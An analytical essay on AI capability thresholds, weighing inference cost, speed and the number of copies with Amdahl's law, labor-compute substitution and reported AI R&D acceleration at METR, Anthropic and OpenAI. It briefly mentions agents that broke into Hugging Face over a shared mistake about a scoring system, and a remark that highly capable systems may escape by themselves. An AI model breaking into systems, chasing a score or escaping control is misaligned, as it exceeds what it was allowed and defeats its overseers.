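Faster copies face a different limit, because some steps in a project can't be sped up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for programming and one for a safety review that nobody can hurry. An AI that programs 30 times as fast finishes its part in about two days, but the review still takes a week. The whole project then takes 1.3 weeks, so it finishes only about 7.7 times as fast.

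This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to explain why adding processors to a computer often helped so little:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the project that gets faster and s is how many times faster that share gets. With f at 90%, even an infinitely fast AI would speed up the whole project only tenfold, and with f at 50%, only twofold. If s is already 30, raising f from 90% to 99% would increase the overall speed-up from 7.7 times to 23 times, far more than making the AI even faster would.

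Software development seems to follow this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law would give a 30% rise in releases if coding was about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed. This may not be the full explanation, since some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

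Whether more copies can get around the slow part depends on what causes the delay. If the review week is spent waiting for a certificate, a company can have a hundred projects waiting at once while its agents work on the next one. Each project still takes 1.3 weeks, but the company finishes many more of them. If the review takes a week of one particular expert's attention, a hundred projects will have to queue for that expert.

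### Speed against number

A copy that works ten times as fast can do anything that ten ordinary copies can do in the same time, unless the work requires ten conversations at once. It can do their tasks one after another, using the results of earlier tasks in later ones. Ten ordinary copies can't always match the fast copy, because some tasks have to be done in order. If a task has 100 steps that each take an ordinary copy a day and depend on the step before, ten ordinary copies still need 100 days, while the fast copy needs ten.

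In the formula above, output is proportional to speed but only to the λ power of the number of workers. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed raises output as much as quadrupling the number of workers, which is the rule Lifland used when he corrected his forecast. The superhuman coder, with 30 copies for each engineer at 30 times the speed, would then do 164 times as much work as one engineer. If output were also proportional to the number of copies, it would do 900 times as much.

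But speed costs money that could have paid for more copies. Suppose an operator can make each instance s times as fast by paying p times as much per token. Each instance then costs s × p times as much per hour, so a fixed budget runs 1/(s × p) as many. At λ = 0.5, the output from that budget changes by a factor of √(s / p), so extra speed is worth buying only if s is greater than p.

| Option | Speed | Price per token | Change in output at λ = 0.5 |
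|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | 12% more |
| Anthropic's first fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times | 35% less |
| DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second instead of 39 | 1.28 times | 2.1 times | 22% less |

So although a fast copy is more useful than several slow ones, an owner with a fixed budget and no deadline may still do better with the slow ones.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

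If three reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a program, and they miss them independently, a majority vote will miss only about 10%. But if the reviewers are copies of one model and all miss the same 20%, the vote will miss 20% too, however many copies vote.

Real copies fall between these extremes, because chance affects what each one writes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were close to the worse extreme in one important way, because talking to each other didn't correct their shared mistake about the scoring system. A reviewer built on a different model may help, and an outside test, such as running the program, helps more.

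Dividing work among more agents also means they have more to communicate. A group of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a group of 1,000 has nearly 500,000. If 10,000 agents each wrote a 2,000-token report every day and read everybody else's, each would have to read 20 million tokens a day, about two thirds of what an agent read in an eight-hour run on the RE-Bench research tasks. A company can avoid most of this reading by putting some agents in charge of others, but then the agents in charge decide what information everyone else gets, and a mistake at the top spreads to the whole group.

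How much extra copies help depends on the kind of task, even when the copies never communicate. In AISI's tests, dividing one budget among ten separate attempts helped far more with broad expert questions than with hard mathematics. Ten short attempts add little on a mathematics problem that is best solved by one long line of thought.

### Do experiments limit AI research?

The most important dispute about returns to AI labor concerns AI research, which needs researchers and also chips to run their experiments. If a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments.

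How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for computing power. A team short of chips can think longer about which experiment to run, look for bugs before starting it and learn more from the result. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the following formula, where L is labor, C is computing power and a is the weight given to labor:

research output = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

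The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ falls far below zero, more of one becomes useless without more of the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a × C^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. More labor then always helps, but each addition helps less than the last.

The table shows what extra labor would do with a fixed stock of chips, if a is a quarter.

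| ρ | 30 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 5.6 | No limit |
| −0.15 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

AI Futures uses a median of −0.15 in its forecasting model and considers zero plausible. The two values give similar results when labor increases 30-fold, but at −0.15 research could never become more than about seven times as fast, however many AI researchers were added. At −1, even a million excellent researchers would make little difference without more chips.

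In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research institute Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a shortage of chips need not stop rapid progress. They consider what would happen if AI systems could do all of AI research but the amount of hardware never changed. Soon after such systems existed, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. But they accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and that training each new generation of AI could take months.

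They answer that an experiment's computing needs can fall, since better algorithms have repeatedly let researchers get the same result with less. Between 2012 and 2017, for instance, the computing needed to run the best image-recognition systems at a given level of performance fell 18-fold. If automated researchers keep finding such improvements, the same chips can run more experiments each month and training runs get shorter, so the obstacles shrink. Eth and Davidson expect the obstacles to slow progress but think it could still keep accelerating.

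Much depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a company's chips can run 20 experiments a year at the size of its best model. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run 40 at that size. But it will probably also use the improvement to train a larger model, and if ideas have to be tested near the new model's size, it can again run only 20. Eth and Davidson's argument is strong if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. Otherwise, most of the gain from better algorithms goes into larger models, and experiments stay as scarce as before.

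OpenAI's researchers seem to have more ideas for experiments than chips to run them on. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security restrictions in August 2026 cut the computing power used for experiments on models of GPT-6 Astra's class by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted to experiments on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If they had been short of ideas, more of the freed hardware would have stood idle.

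### A model in which extra copies don't matter

A forecast from February 2026 gives labor a small role but still predicts very fast progress. It appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, and uses a Cobb-Douglas formula:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is now human labor, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set the returns to labor and to computing. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. Each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI can do half the tasks, and ten times as many when it can do 90%.

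Extra AI copies have no effect in Kwa's model because he assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that people are always the bottleneck. This is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast AI. He also assumes that AI never takes over quite all of the tasks.

In Kwa's model, labor accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined exponents, which puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35. Automating 90% of research tasks would therefore make research only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. Kwa expects computing power to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and by his formula one year of that growth would make research 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast, about the same gain as from the automation. He notes that automation adds parallel labor, which is a poor substitute for the serial labor needed to finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

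Kwa's median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in 2032, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Computing power and automation both keep growing, so the increase doesn't have to come from either one alone. A company could therefore be short of chips the whole time and still speed up enormously over several years. The numbers are educated guesses, and Kwa says he spent only about 15 hours on the model.

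He also disagrees with AI Futures about ρ. AI Futures rejects ρ = 0 because it would mean that unlimited computing power could produce unlimited progress with the same number of people. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible. The choice of ρ also has little effect on his forecast, because the ratio of labor to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it covers. The choice would matter much more in the case Eth and Davidson consider, where the number of researchers could jump by orders of magnitude while the chips stayed the same.

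### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

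Employees using the most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A 12-fold rise in labor would have that effect if the exponent on labor were about 0.22, which is near the middle of Kwa's range.

The agreement may be partly luck. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. It also applies to a model that staff had only recently started using, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year. With an earlier model, staff had reported half the gain, which would put the exponent at 0.30.

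The estimate of the pace is uncertain too. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the tests also have clear right answers, which real research often lacks.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a point for Eth and Davidson's side, although it is hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the organization discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops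 better AI.)

Returns can diminish steeply without there being a bottleneck. An exponent of 0.22 means that each doubling of labor speeds up research by about 16%, with no ceiling. If AI labor doubles every month or two, those small gains add up quickly. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

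### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much AI labor its own researchers use. The August figures come from its September report, and most of the October figures come from a November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The spending figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they overstate what the company itself pays.

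| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's use per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Use per day at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agents' working time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 for each day of human work | 5.7 for each researcher per calendar day |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the last figure for October and reports that it is 11 times the level in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over 10% had run at least 16.

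Spending has grown faster than working time. Between mid-August and October, the median researcher's spending quadrupled, while the agents' working time rose from 3.1 days to 5.7. The two working-time figures use different denominators, but even if people work only five days out of seven, the rise is still only about 2.6-fold. Willison (2026) read June spending off OpenAI's chart as about $150 a day, which implies that spending rose roughly 16-fold in four months, while working time rose 11-fold in five months.

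An hour of an agent's time has therefore become more expensive, probably in part because researchers switched to a better model with more expensive tokens. Spending jumped in late July, and Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Agents may also be producing more tokens per hour. Part of the gap could arise because the spending figure is a median while the time figure seems to be an average.

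An engineer who earns $500,000 a year costs about $2,080 per working day, and the median researcher now uses more than that in AI each day at list prices. Greenblatt's measure of labor acceleration allows a company to spend as much on AI as on salaries, and OpenAI may be near that limit. The value of OpenAI's coding-agent usage has recently been doubling about once a month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*), and at that rate it would soon exceed any company's payroll.

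Agents still often need human help. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents were finishing an estimated 35% of such tasks on their own, up from 13% in March, and 46% of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23%. OpenAI puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs its models. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than from better models.

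If agents did 35% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would make the company about 1.5 times as fast. This calculation is crude, because an agent that needs one correction may still save hours. But a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff produced a similar estimate. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are as useful as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as useful, far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

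The companies asked different questions about different models. An employee who says that AI makes them 12 times as productive may be thinking only of the tasks they now give to AI, while one who imagines losing four in ten colleagues also considers their judgment and ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents. Respondents thus treated a smaller cut in computing as equal to a larger cut in staff, which fits the view that chips are the scarcer input.

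Another poll is relevant to OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. At a company with 1,000 researchers, a threshold of 1,000 extra engineers might thus be met by agents that together work many more hours than 1,000 people.

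So far, the extra labor has had only a modest effect on the measured pace of progress. By OpenAI's count, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the field since late 2024. But most of the growth in agent use came after June, and the models that researchers built with that help have only begun to appear in the scores.

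## What are the arguments for leaving cost and copies out?

Anyone who includes the number of copies in a capability level has to decide how well the work divides among them, whose chips they run on and what those chips cost. A single-instance definition describes only what one copy can do, so it avoids these questions and leaves cost and the number of copies to a later risk estimate.

### Ability and resources

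In ordinary speech, price isn't part of ability. A surgeon who charges $1 million for an operation can be as able as one who charges $10,000. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical account, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Model B reliably does an hour of engineering, so it has that capability whether the hour costs $2,000 or $2 million.

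Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, develop the idea in more detail. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and they separate what a system can do from its "affordances", which are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it for affecting the world. This leads to three kinds of capability:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any affordances at all. A chatbot whose weights sit unused on a disk still has the absolute capability to chat.
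- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A model without an internet connection can't browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances it could get for itself. GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers but succeed by finding a calculator online.

Giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues list the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance, and they suggest making an AI ask permission before it spends money or creates new instances of itself. They don't discuss the price of inference, but money, chips and extra copies all fit their definition of an affordance. On this view, A and B have the same absolute capability to do engineering,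 and an owner with $10 million a month can simply make more use of A's.

Separating capabilities from affordances is the best theoretical case for leaving scale out of a capability level. Scale still matters on this view, since Sharkey and colleagues want more auditing as either capabilities or affordances increase. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also separates the two, treating capabilities as a ceiling and affordances as part of what determines how close a system gets to it.

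*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) instead defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has access to. By this definition, a chatbot gains a capability when someone connects it to the internet.

A more serious difficulty is that Sharkey and colleagues' distinction seems to count some uses of inference compute as capabilities and others as affordances. They treat a prompt that makes a model reason step by step as part of the system, so it changes what the system can do, but they treat a program that passes work between several copies as an affordance. An operator might spend the same extra chip time on longer reasoning or on more copies, and only the longer reasoning would count as a change in capability. The distinction therefore supports leaving out the number of copies more clearly than leaving out each copy's compute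 budget.

### A model that changes level without changing

If capability levels include a cost requirement, a model can reach a higher level because chips became cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if a level required B to be as cheap as an engineer, B would reach it about six years after its release with no change to its parameters.

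This is awkward for anyone who wants a level to depend only on the model. A forecaster couldn't give one date for when B reached the level without specifying a price list, and a developer couldn't test B once and treat the result as permanent.

Prices can also rise, which may be worse. Suppose a model cost $200 an hour to run in February 2026, when the rental price of computing was at a low point. Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the rental price has since risen by more than 40%, so the model would now cost at least $280 an hour. It would no longer meet the clause it met in February, and its developer could claim that the model no longer needed the protections that came with the level.

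The reply is that a threshold should change when the danger does. If B's price fell to $2 an hour, its owner could run 31,000 workers instead of 31, and a level that stayed the same would not reflect this. Over long periods, costs can change so much that it would be odd to describe the situations before and after in the same way. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computing, adjusted for inflation, fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006.

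Leaving out cost doesn't make levels completely stable either. Even when a model's weights don't change, it can perform better with better prompts or a database to search. Sharkey and colleagues recommend a new audit when a developer changes either one.

Falling prices affect every clause that uses money, but such a clause is often meant to change a model's level when prices fall. Rising prices are a problem only for a clause that lets a model return to a lower level.

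### Prices that AI itself moves

A deeper problem is that AI can change the prices in its own definition. This led Greenblatt to drop "2x cheaper" from TED-AI, his milestone for AI that outperforms top human experts. He explains the problem in a footnote to *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Once AI can do everything the experts do, employers will want more chips and fewer experts. Wages will fall and computing will become more expensive until employers hardly care which they hire. (He makes an exception for work that requires trust, and for wages that are slow to adjust.)

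Suppose an expert charges $200 an hour, and an AI needs 20 hours on an H100 chip to do an hour of the expert's work. At $2 per chip-hour, the AI costs $40, so it easily meets the original clause. Employers then compete for scarce chips and push the rent up to $6 per chip-hour, while experts who are losing work cut their rate to $125. The AI now costs $120 for the same work.

The system works just as well as before, but it no longer meets the clause because it is now only 4% cheaper than the expert. The price gap narrowed because the system was good enough to transform the market for experts.

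Greenblatt suggests fixing this by using the wages and compute prices we would expect if AI had not automated any labor. The last column of the table applies this fix two years later, assuming experts' rates had been rising 3% a year and chip rents falling 30% a year.

| | Before | Two years later, market prices | Two years later, extrapolated prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of an expert's time | $200 | $125 | $212 |
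| One hour on an H100 | $2 | $6 | $0.98 |
| The AI's cost for the same work | $40 | $120 | about $20 |
| How many times cheaper the AI is | 5 | 1.04 | 11 |

The repair works in the example because the example supplies the trends. In practice, nobody can observe the extrapolated prices, and they depend on which years we extrapolate from. If we start from 2006 to 2021, we would expect the cost of computing to halve every two years, but if we start from February 2026, we would expect it to rise, partly because demand for AI has already affected the price. The gap between these forecasts would grow as we get further from a world without AI labor.

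One reader objected that, even at fixed prices, doing the work for half what people charge isn't very impressive. Suppose the world pays $20 trillion a year for mental work and spends $500 billion on running AI. If every dollar of computing replaced two dollars of human work, AI would do $1 trillion of that work, or 5%. A clause with fixed prices can therefore show that AI is cheaper than people without showing how much of it anyone can buy. The reader accepted that the objection has less force against a real TED-AI, because its abilities would be uneven.

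In another discussion under the post, a commenter raised a problem for any comparison with human labor, including Greenblatt's measure of labor acceleration. Companies now use AI models to generate and grade training data for other models, in quantities that no human staff would attempt, so it's hard to say what people would have charged for this work. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees might otherwise do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter pointed out that an AI might be mediocre at employees' usual tasks, yet so good at mass-producing training material that it set off very rapid progress. A clause that compares the AI's cost with the staff's could miss such an AI.

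### Computing at 15 times the price

The podcast host Patel argues that if one H100 chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, because companies pay engineers that much. This is 15 times today's rental price.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' accounts. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while AI companies' computing power has been growing threefold. If both trends continued, the companies would have to earn more from each chip. They could use more of their chips to serve customers, but that would leave fewer for training the next model. They could also raise their profit margins, but if they did only that, margins would have to reach about 95%, which he finds hard to believe. So he expects chips to become more expensive.

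Supply can't easily catch up. Patel attributes its threefold yearly growth to better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and AI's growing share of the most advanced chip production (1.8 times). That share can't grow much more once AI uses nearly all of this production, and he expects this limit to begin to matter by the end of 2027.

Even a 15-fold increase in rent wouldn't make employers indifferent between the AI and an engineer, because a chip can work all year round. A rent of $250,000 a year is about $28.50 an hour, while an engineer on the same salary who works 2,000 hours costs $125 an hour. If the AI worked at a person's pace, it would still be over four times cheaper. Greenblatt's original clause would hold until the rent passed about $550,000 a year, if engineers' pay stayed the same. But before the increase, the AI would have been more than 60 times cheaper, so a clause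 requiring it to be 30 times cheaper would fail well before the rent reached Patel's figure.

Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's blog objected that he had confused the value of the work with the price of the chip. If many companies offered equally good AI engineers, competition would push the price down and most of the benefit would go to customers. They also disputed his comparison with skilled immigration, which economists generally think doesn't lower wages in the long run. Immigrants create work for others by spending their wages, but an AI doesn't, and a company can copy an AI much faster than people can move. Patel had already conceded that the shock might be too large and sudden for the comparison to hold, and that computing should eventually become cheap again. His figure is best read as a rough upper range for a few years of shortage.

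Another reader pointed out that if models became efficient fast enough, a fixed level of ability could become cheaper even if computing cost ten times as much. Epoch AI expects something like this. It thinks a chip shortage would raise the price of the best models, while most users would move to smaller models that soon matched the older ones. A cost clause would then be least reliable for the newest models, which safety policies mainly address.

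How much a rise in the price of computing reduces the danger from A depends on who owns the chips. If the price rose 15-fold, an attacker renting chips with $10 million a month could run only about 2,100 of A's human-equivalent workers instead of 31,000. A company with its own data center could run as many as before, although it would give up more rent by using the chips itself. Under a clause that used the rental price, A would count as less dangerous in both cases.

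Changing prices are a problem only for definitions that measure cost in money. A definition that gives an AI a set share of a company's chips, such as the Automated Coder's 5%, doesn't change with the rental price of those chips. Changing prices are therefore a good reason to avoid clauses that compare a market price with a wage, but a weak reason to ignore how much computing an AI needs.

### One model, several owners

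Suppose a level requires an AI to "do the work of 1,000 engineers". With A, that much work costs $320,000 a month. A laboratory that spends $10 million a month on running A could easily afford it, while a gang with $20,000 a month would get the work of about 62 engineers. Whether A reached the level would therefore depend on who was running it, even though the model file was the same. A regulator who asked for A's level could only be told which owners can reach it.

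Another reason to judge a model by what it could do, and ignore its current owner's budget, is that the owner may not keep sole control of it. A company can sell a model, publish its weights or lose them to a thief. Sharkey and colleagues note that the most capable systems are the most attractive to thieves and the most likely to be able to escape by themselves. Capabilities and affordances are separate in theory, but a very capable system is more likely to end up with resources that nobody meant to give it.

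Capability levels could leave out cost and copies if a separate rule covered them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, published a proposal for regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI rather than the individual models. The rules might apply once a company spends more than a certain amount a year on computing or on AI research. A model's level could then describe its abilities, and the company's duties could depend on its size. This wouldn't cover people who steal a model, because they are unlikely to report their spending.

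The argument is much stronger against counting copies than against counting cost, because the number of copies depends directly on how many chips the owner has, while the cost of a task depends mostly on the model and the hardware. Owners do pay different rates. According to Patel, Google rents chips from SpaceX at about twice the usual price. But that difference is small next to the thousandfold gap between A and B.

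Some thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's level for weapons, already mention actors. A threshold that counts copies can do the same by specifying a kind of attacker, but the objection still applies if it doesn't.

### An expensive demonstration

Probably the most important argument for leaving cost out is that an expensive capability today is an early sign of a cheap one later. This argument draws on Pilz and colleagues, who describe two effects of more efficient computing. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can have it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead.

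Together, the two effects mean that the biggest spenders usually discover a dangerous capability first. Moderately rich companies get it next, and eventually individuals do. Pilz and colleagues write about training costs, which can fall quickly. Training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model.

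The time between a capability's discovery and wide access to it is the time available to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want the big developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and tell governments what they find. A developer could also use its better model to repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or run more and faster copies than the attackers can. Pilz and colleagues fear that defense may not be possible in some fields, such as biology, even with a better model. Early notice would then be more valuable, since governments might want to restrict the capability before it spreads.

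A cost clause uses up this time. If costs fall tenfold a year, an alarm that waited until AI could do B's work at an engineer's wage would go off about 11 months later than one that ignored cost. The general rule is:

highest cost at which the alarm should go off = affordable cost × (yearly fall)^(years needed to prepare)

If defenses take two years to build and inference costs fall tenfold a year, people need to hear about a capability while it still costs 100 times what attackers can afford. If costs fall fivefold a year, the multiple is 25, and if they fall 13-fold, it is 169.

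A cost limit can exclude useful evidence of what a model can do, as the Erdős test shows. The test had a published limit of $300, so it was fair to leave Astra's $405 disproof out of the score. But for a dangerous capability, it would make little sense to ignore a success because it went $105 over the limit.

Using every expensive success as a warning has two problems. First, some capabilities may not get cheap as soon as expected. McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on tasks the models could already solve. Newer models needed fewer tokens on four of six tests, including hacking challenges, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Costs may fall more slowly on tasks like those in the last two tests. Second, someone has to pay for the expensive demonstration. A company that had to delay a release after any success, however expensive, would have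 a good reason not to look for one.

This argument applies more widely than the others because it holds however carefully someone writes the clause, as long as the limit is close to what people can afford now. A much higher limit could still make sense. A capability that costs ten million times too much would take seven years to become affordable even if costs fell tenfold every year, and few companies would want to delay a release over it.

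### Counting scale twice, or not at all

Including scale in a capability level can also lead a risk analyst to count scale twice. Suppose the analyst estimates danger by multiplying the harm one copy can do by the number of copies somebody could run. On a budget of $10 million a month, A comes out 1,000 times as dangerous as B. If the analyst measures harm per copy with a capability rating that is already 1,000 times as high for A because A is cheap, A comes out a million times as dangerous. Real assessments are rarely this mechanical, but a company could easily give A a higher level for being cheap, then count the low cost again when it reviews how widely A will be used.

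A simple pass-or-fail threshold can cause the opposite error. B fails the cost clause, so the company never reaches the stage where it would ask how many copies a government could run. If the threshold had left out cost, B would have passed and the company would have considered scale once, at the right stage.

This only works if somebody does consider scale later. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws that set thresholds by training compute and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can get the abilities of a leading model while staying below such a threshold. They identify four ways to do it:

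- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending much more than usual on inference.

*Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but don't govern what happens after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly warns that policymakers may underestimate a model's effect on the world if they leave out inference compute.

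A sentence in the policy saying where scale should be counted would prevent double counting. It's harder to notice when nobody has counted scale at all, because each person involved can reasonably assume that somebody else did.

### Opening a lock by trying every key

The first argument against the single-instance view is that even people who never mention cost assume some limit on time and computing when they say a system "can" do something. An ordinary laptop can break modern encryption in the sense that it can try every possible key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and at a billion tries a second, checking them all would take about 10^22 years. Nobody would say that the laptop has a dangerous capability, because the job would take too much time and computing.

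The philosophical account of capability has a similar unstated limit. It requires a system to succeed "reliably", and a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts isn't reliable. But if a program can recognize a correct answer, a system that makes 500 independent attempts with the same model would succeed about 99% of the time. Whether we count the system as capable therefore depends on how many attempts we allow it, which is a decision about its budget.

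Anyone who tests a model has to set limits on what counts as a capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. They also limit the tokens in each run, and on the hacking challenges all ten models were still improving when they reached that limit. If absolute capabilities include everything a system could do with any resources, no test can measure them completely. Sharkey and colleagues accept this, writing that tests of behavior can show that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one.

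A commenter on Greenblatt's post concluded that levels have to be defined by resources, since an AI might succeed only with an "obscene" amount of computing. Another replied that the gap between what a model can do at a reasonable cost and at an absurd one may stay small. If each new model improves by more than that gap, most abilities will go from impossible to affordable within about one model generation, and cost will hardly affect when a level is reached.

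The results on the Erdős conjectures and the mathematics competition suggest a small gap. But in AISI's hacking tests, a larger budget took the best models from two-hour tasks, the length of a short exercise, to 14-hour tasks, the length of a serious attack.

When two systems differ greatly in cost, a level that ignores cost groups an almost unusable system with a dangerous one. Suppose a company's policy requires it to guard the weights, limit customers' use and warn the government whenever a model can do a month of expert hacking, as A and B both can. Guarding B's weights still makes sense, but strict limits on customers make less sense when a month of B's work costs $320,000 and human experts charge $16,000. The government should hear about both models and their costs, because ordinary criminals can already afford attacks using A but may not be able to afford the same attacks using B for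 another year or two.

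## How can a threshold state its budget, speed and number of copies?

Model B costs a thousand times as much to run as model A, so a policy that covers both has to account for cost. Policymakers could put a spending limit in the threshold, compare the AI with human workers, or report the cost separately. Writing out the thresholds and trying them on the same cases is the easiest way to see what each choice catches and misses.

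### What a complete clause specifies

Published thresholds usually leave several of these open:

| What to specify | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and reliability | Half of a set of research projects that take an expert 40 hours | One lucky success counts as much as steady work |
| Budget for each task | $20,000 | A tester can stop early and record a failure |
| Total budget, and whose it is | 5% of the developer's compute | Nobody knows whether to picture a gang or a government |
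| Speed | One week for each project | An AI that takes three years counts as a replacement |
| Instances running at once | Up to 1,000 | Testers try one copy and attackers use many |
| Human comparison | Engineers without AI tools | The bar rises whenever people get better tools |
| Date and basis of prices | Chip rents on October 1, 2026 | The developer picks whichever price suits it |

A clause can allow any speed or any number of copies, as the Automated Coder does, but it should do so on purpose.

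### Five drafts

The five drafts below are illustrations, not proposals from the literature. They all concern automated research at the company in the earlier examples, which has 1,000 research engineers at $260 an hour and spends $10 billion a year on compute.

**A test at a fixed budget**

> A model reaches the threshold if one instance completes at least 50 of 100 machine learning projects that each take an expert 40 hours. Each project may take the model up to one week and cost up to $20,000 at chip rental prices on October 1, 2026.

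A project costs $80 with A and $80,000 with B, so A reaches the threshold, but B uses up the budget a quarter of the way through each project. Both would reach the threshold if the limit were $100,000.

**A clause relative to human cost**

> A model reaches the threshold if it can do all the work of the developer's research engineers, at their present pace, for no more than those engineers cost without AI tools. The model's cost covers this month's rent for the chips it runs on, but not for the chips used in experiments.

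A could do the engineers' work for about $3.8 million a year, against a payroll of $500 million. B would cost $3.8 billion and would not meet the threshold. The draft leaves out the cost of experiments, which could obscure the difference between A and B.

**An indifference test**

> A model reaches the threshold if the developer's research would go at least as fast without its research engineers as it would without AI. The developer may use 5% of its present compute to run the model.

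The 5% is worth $500 million a year. As with the Automated Coder, that is ample for A but far too little for B.

**A measured effect**

> A developer reaches the threshold if, over twelve months, AI makes its best models improve at least twice as fast as they did in 2024.

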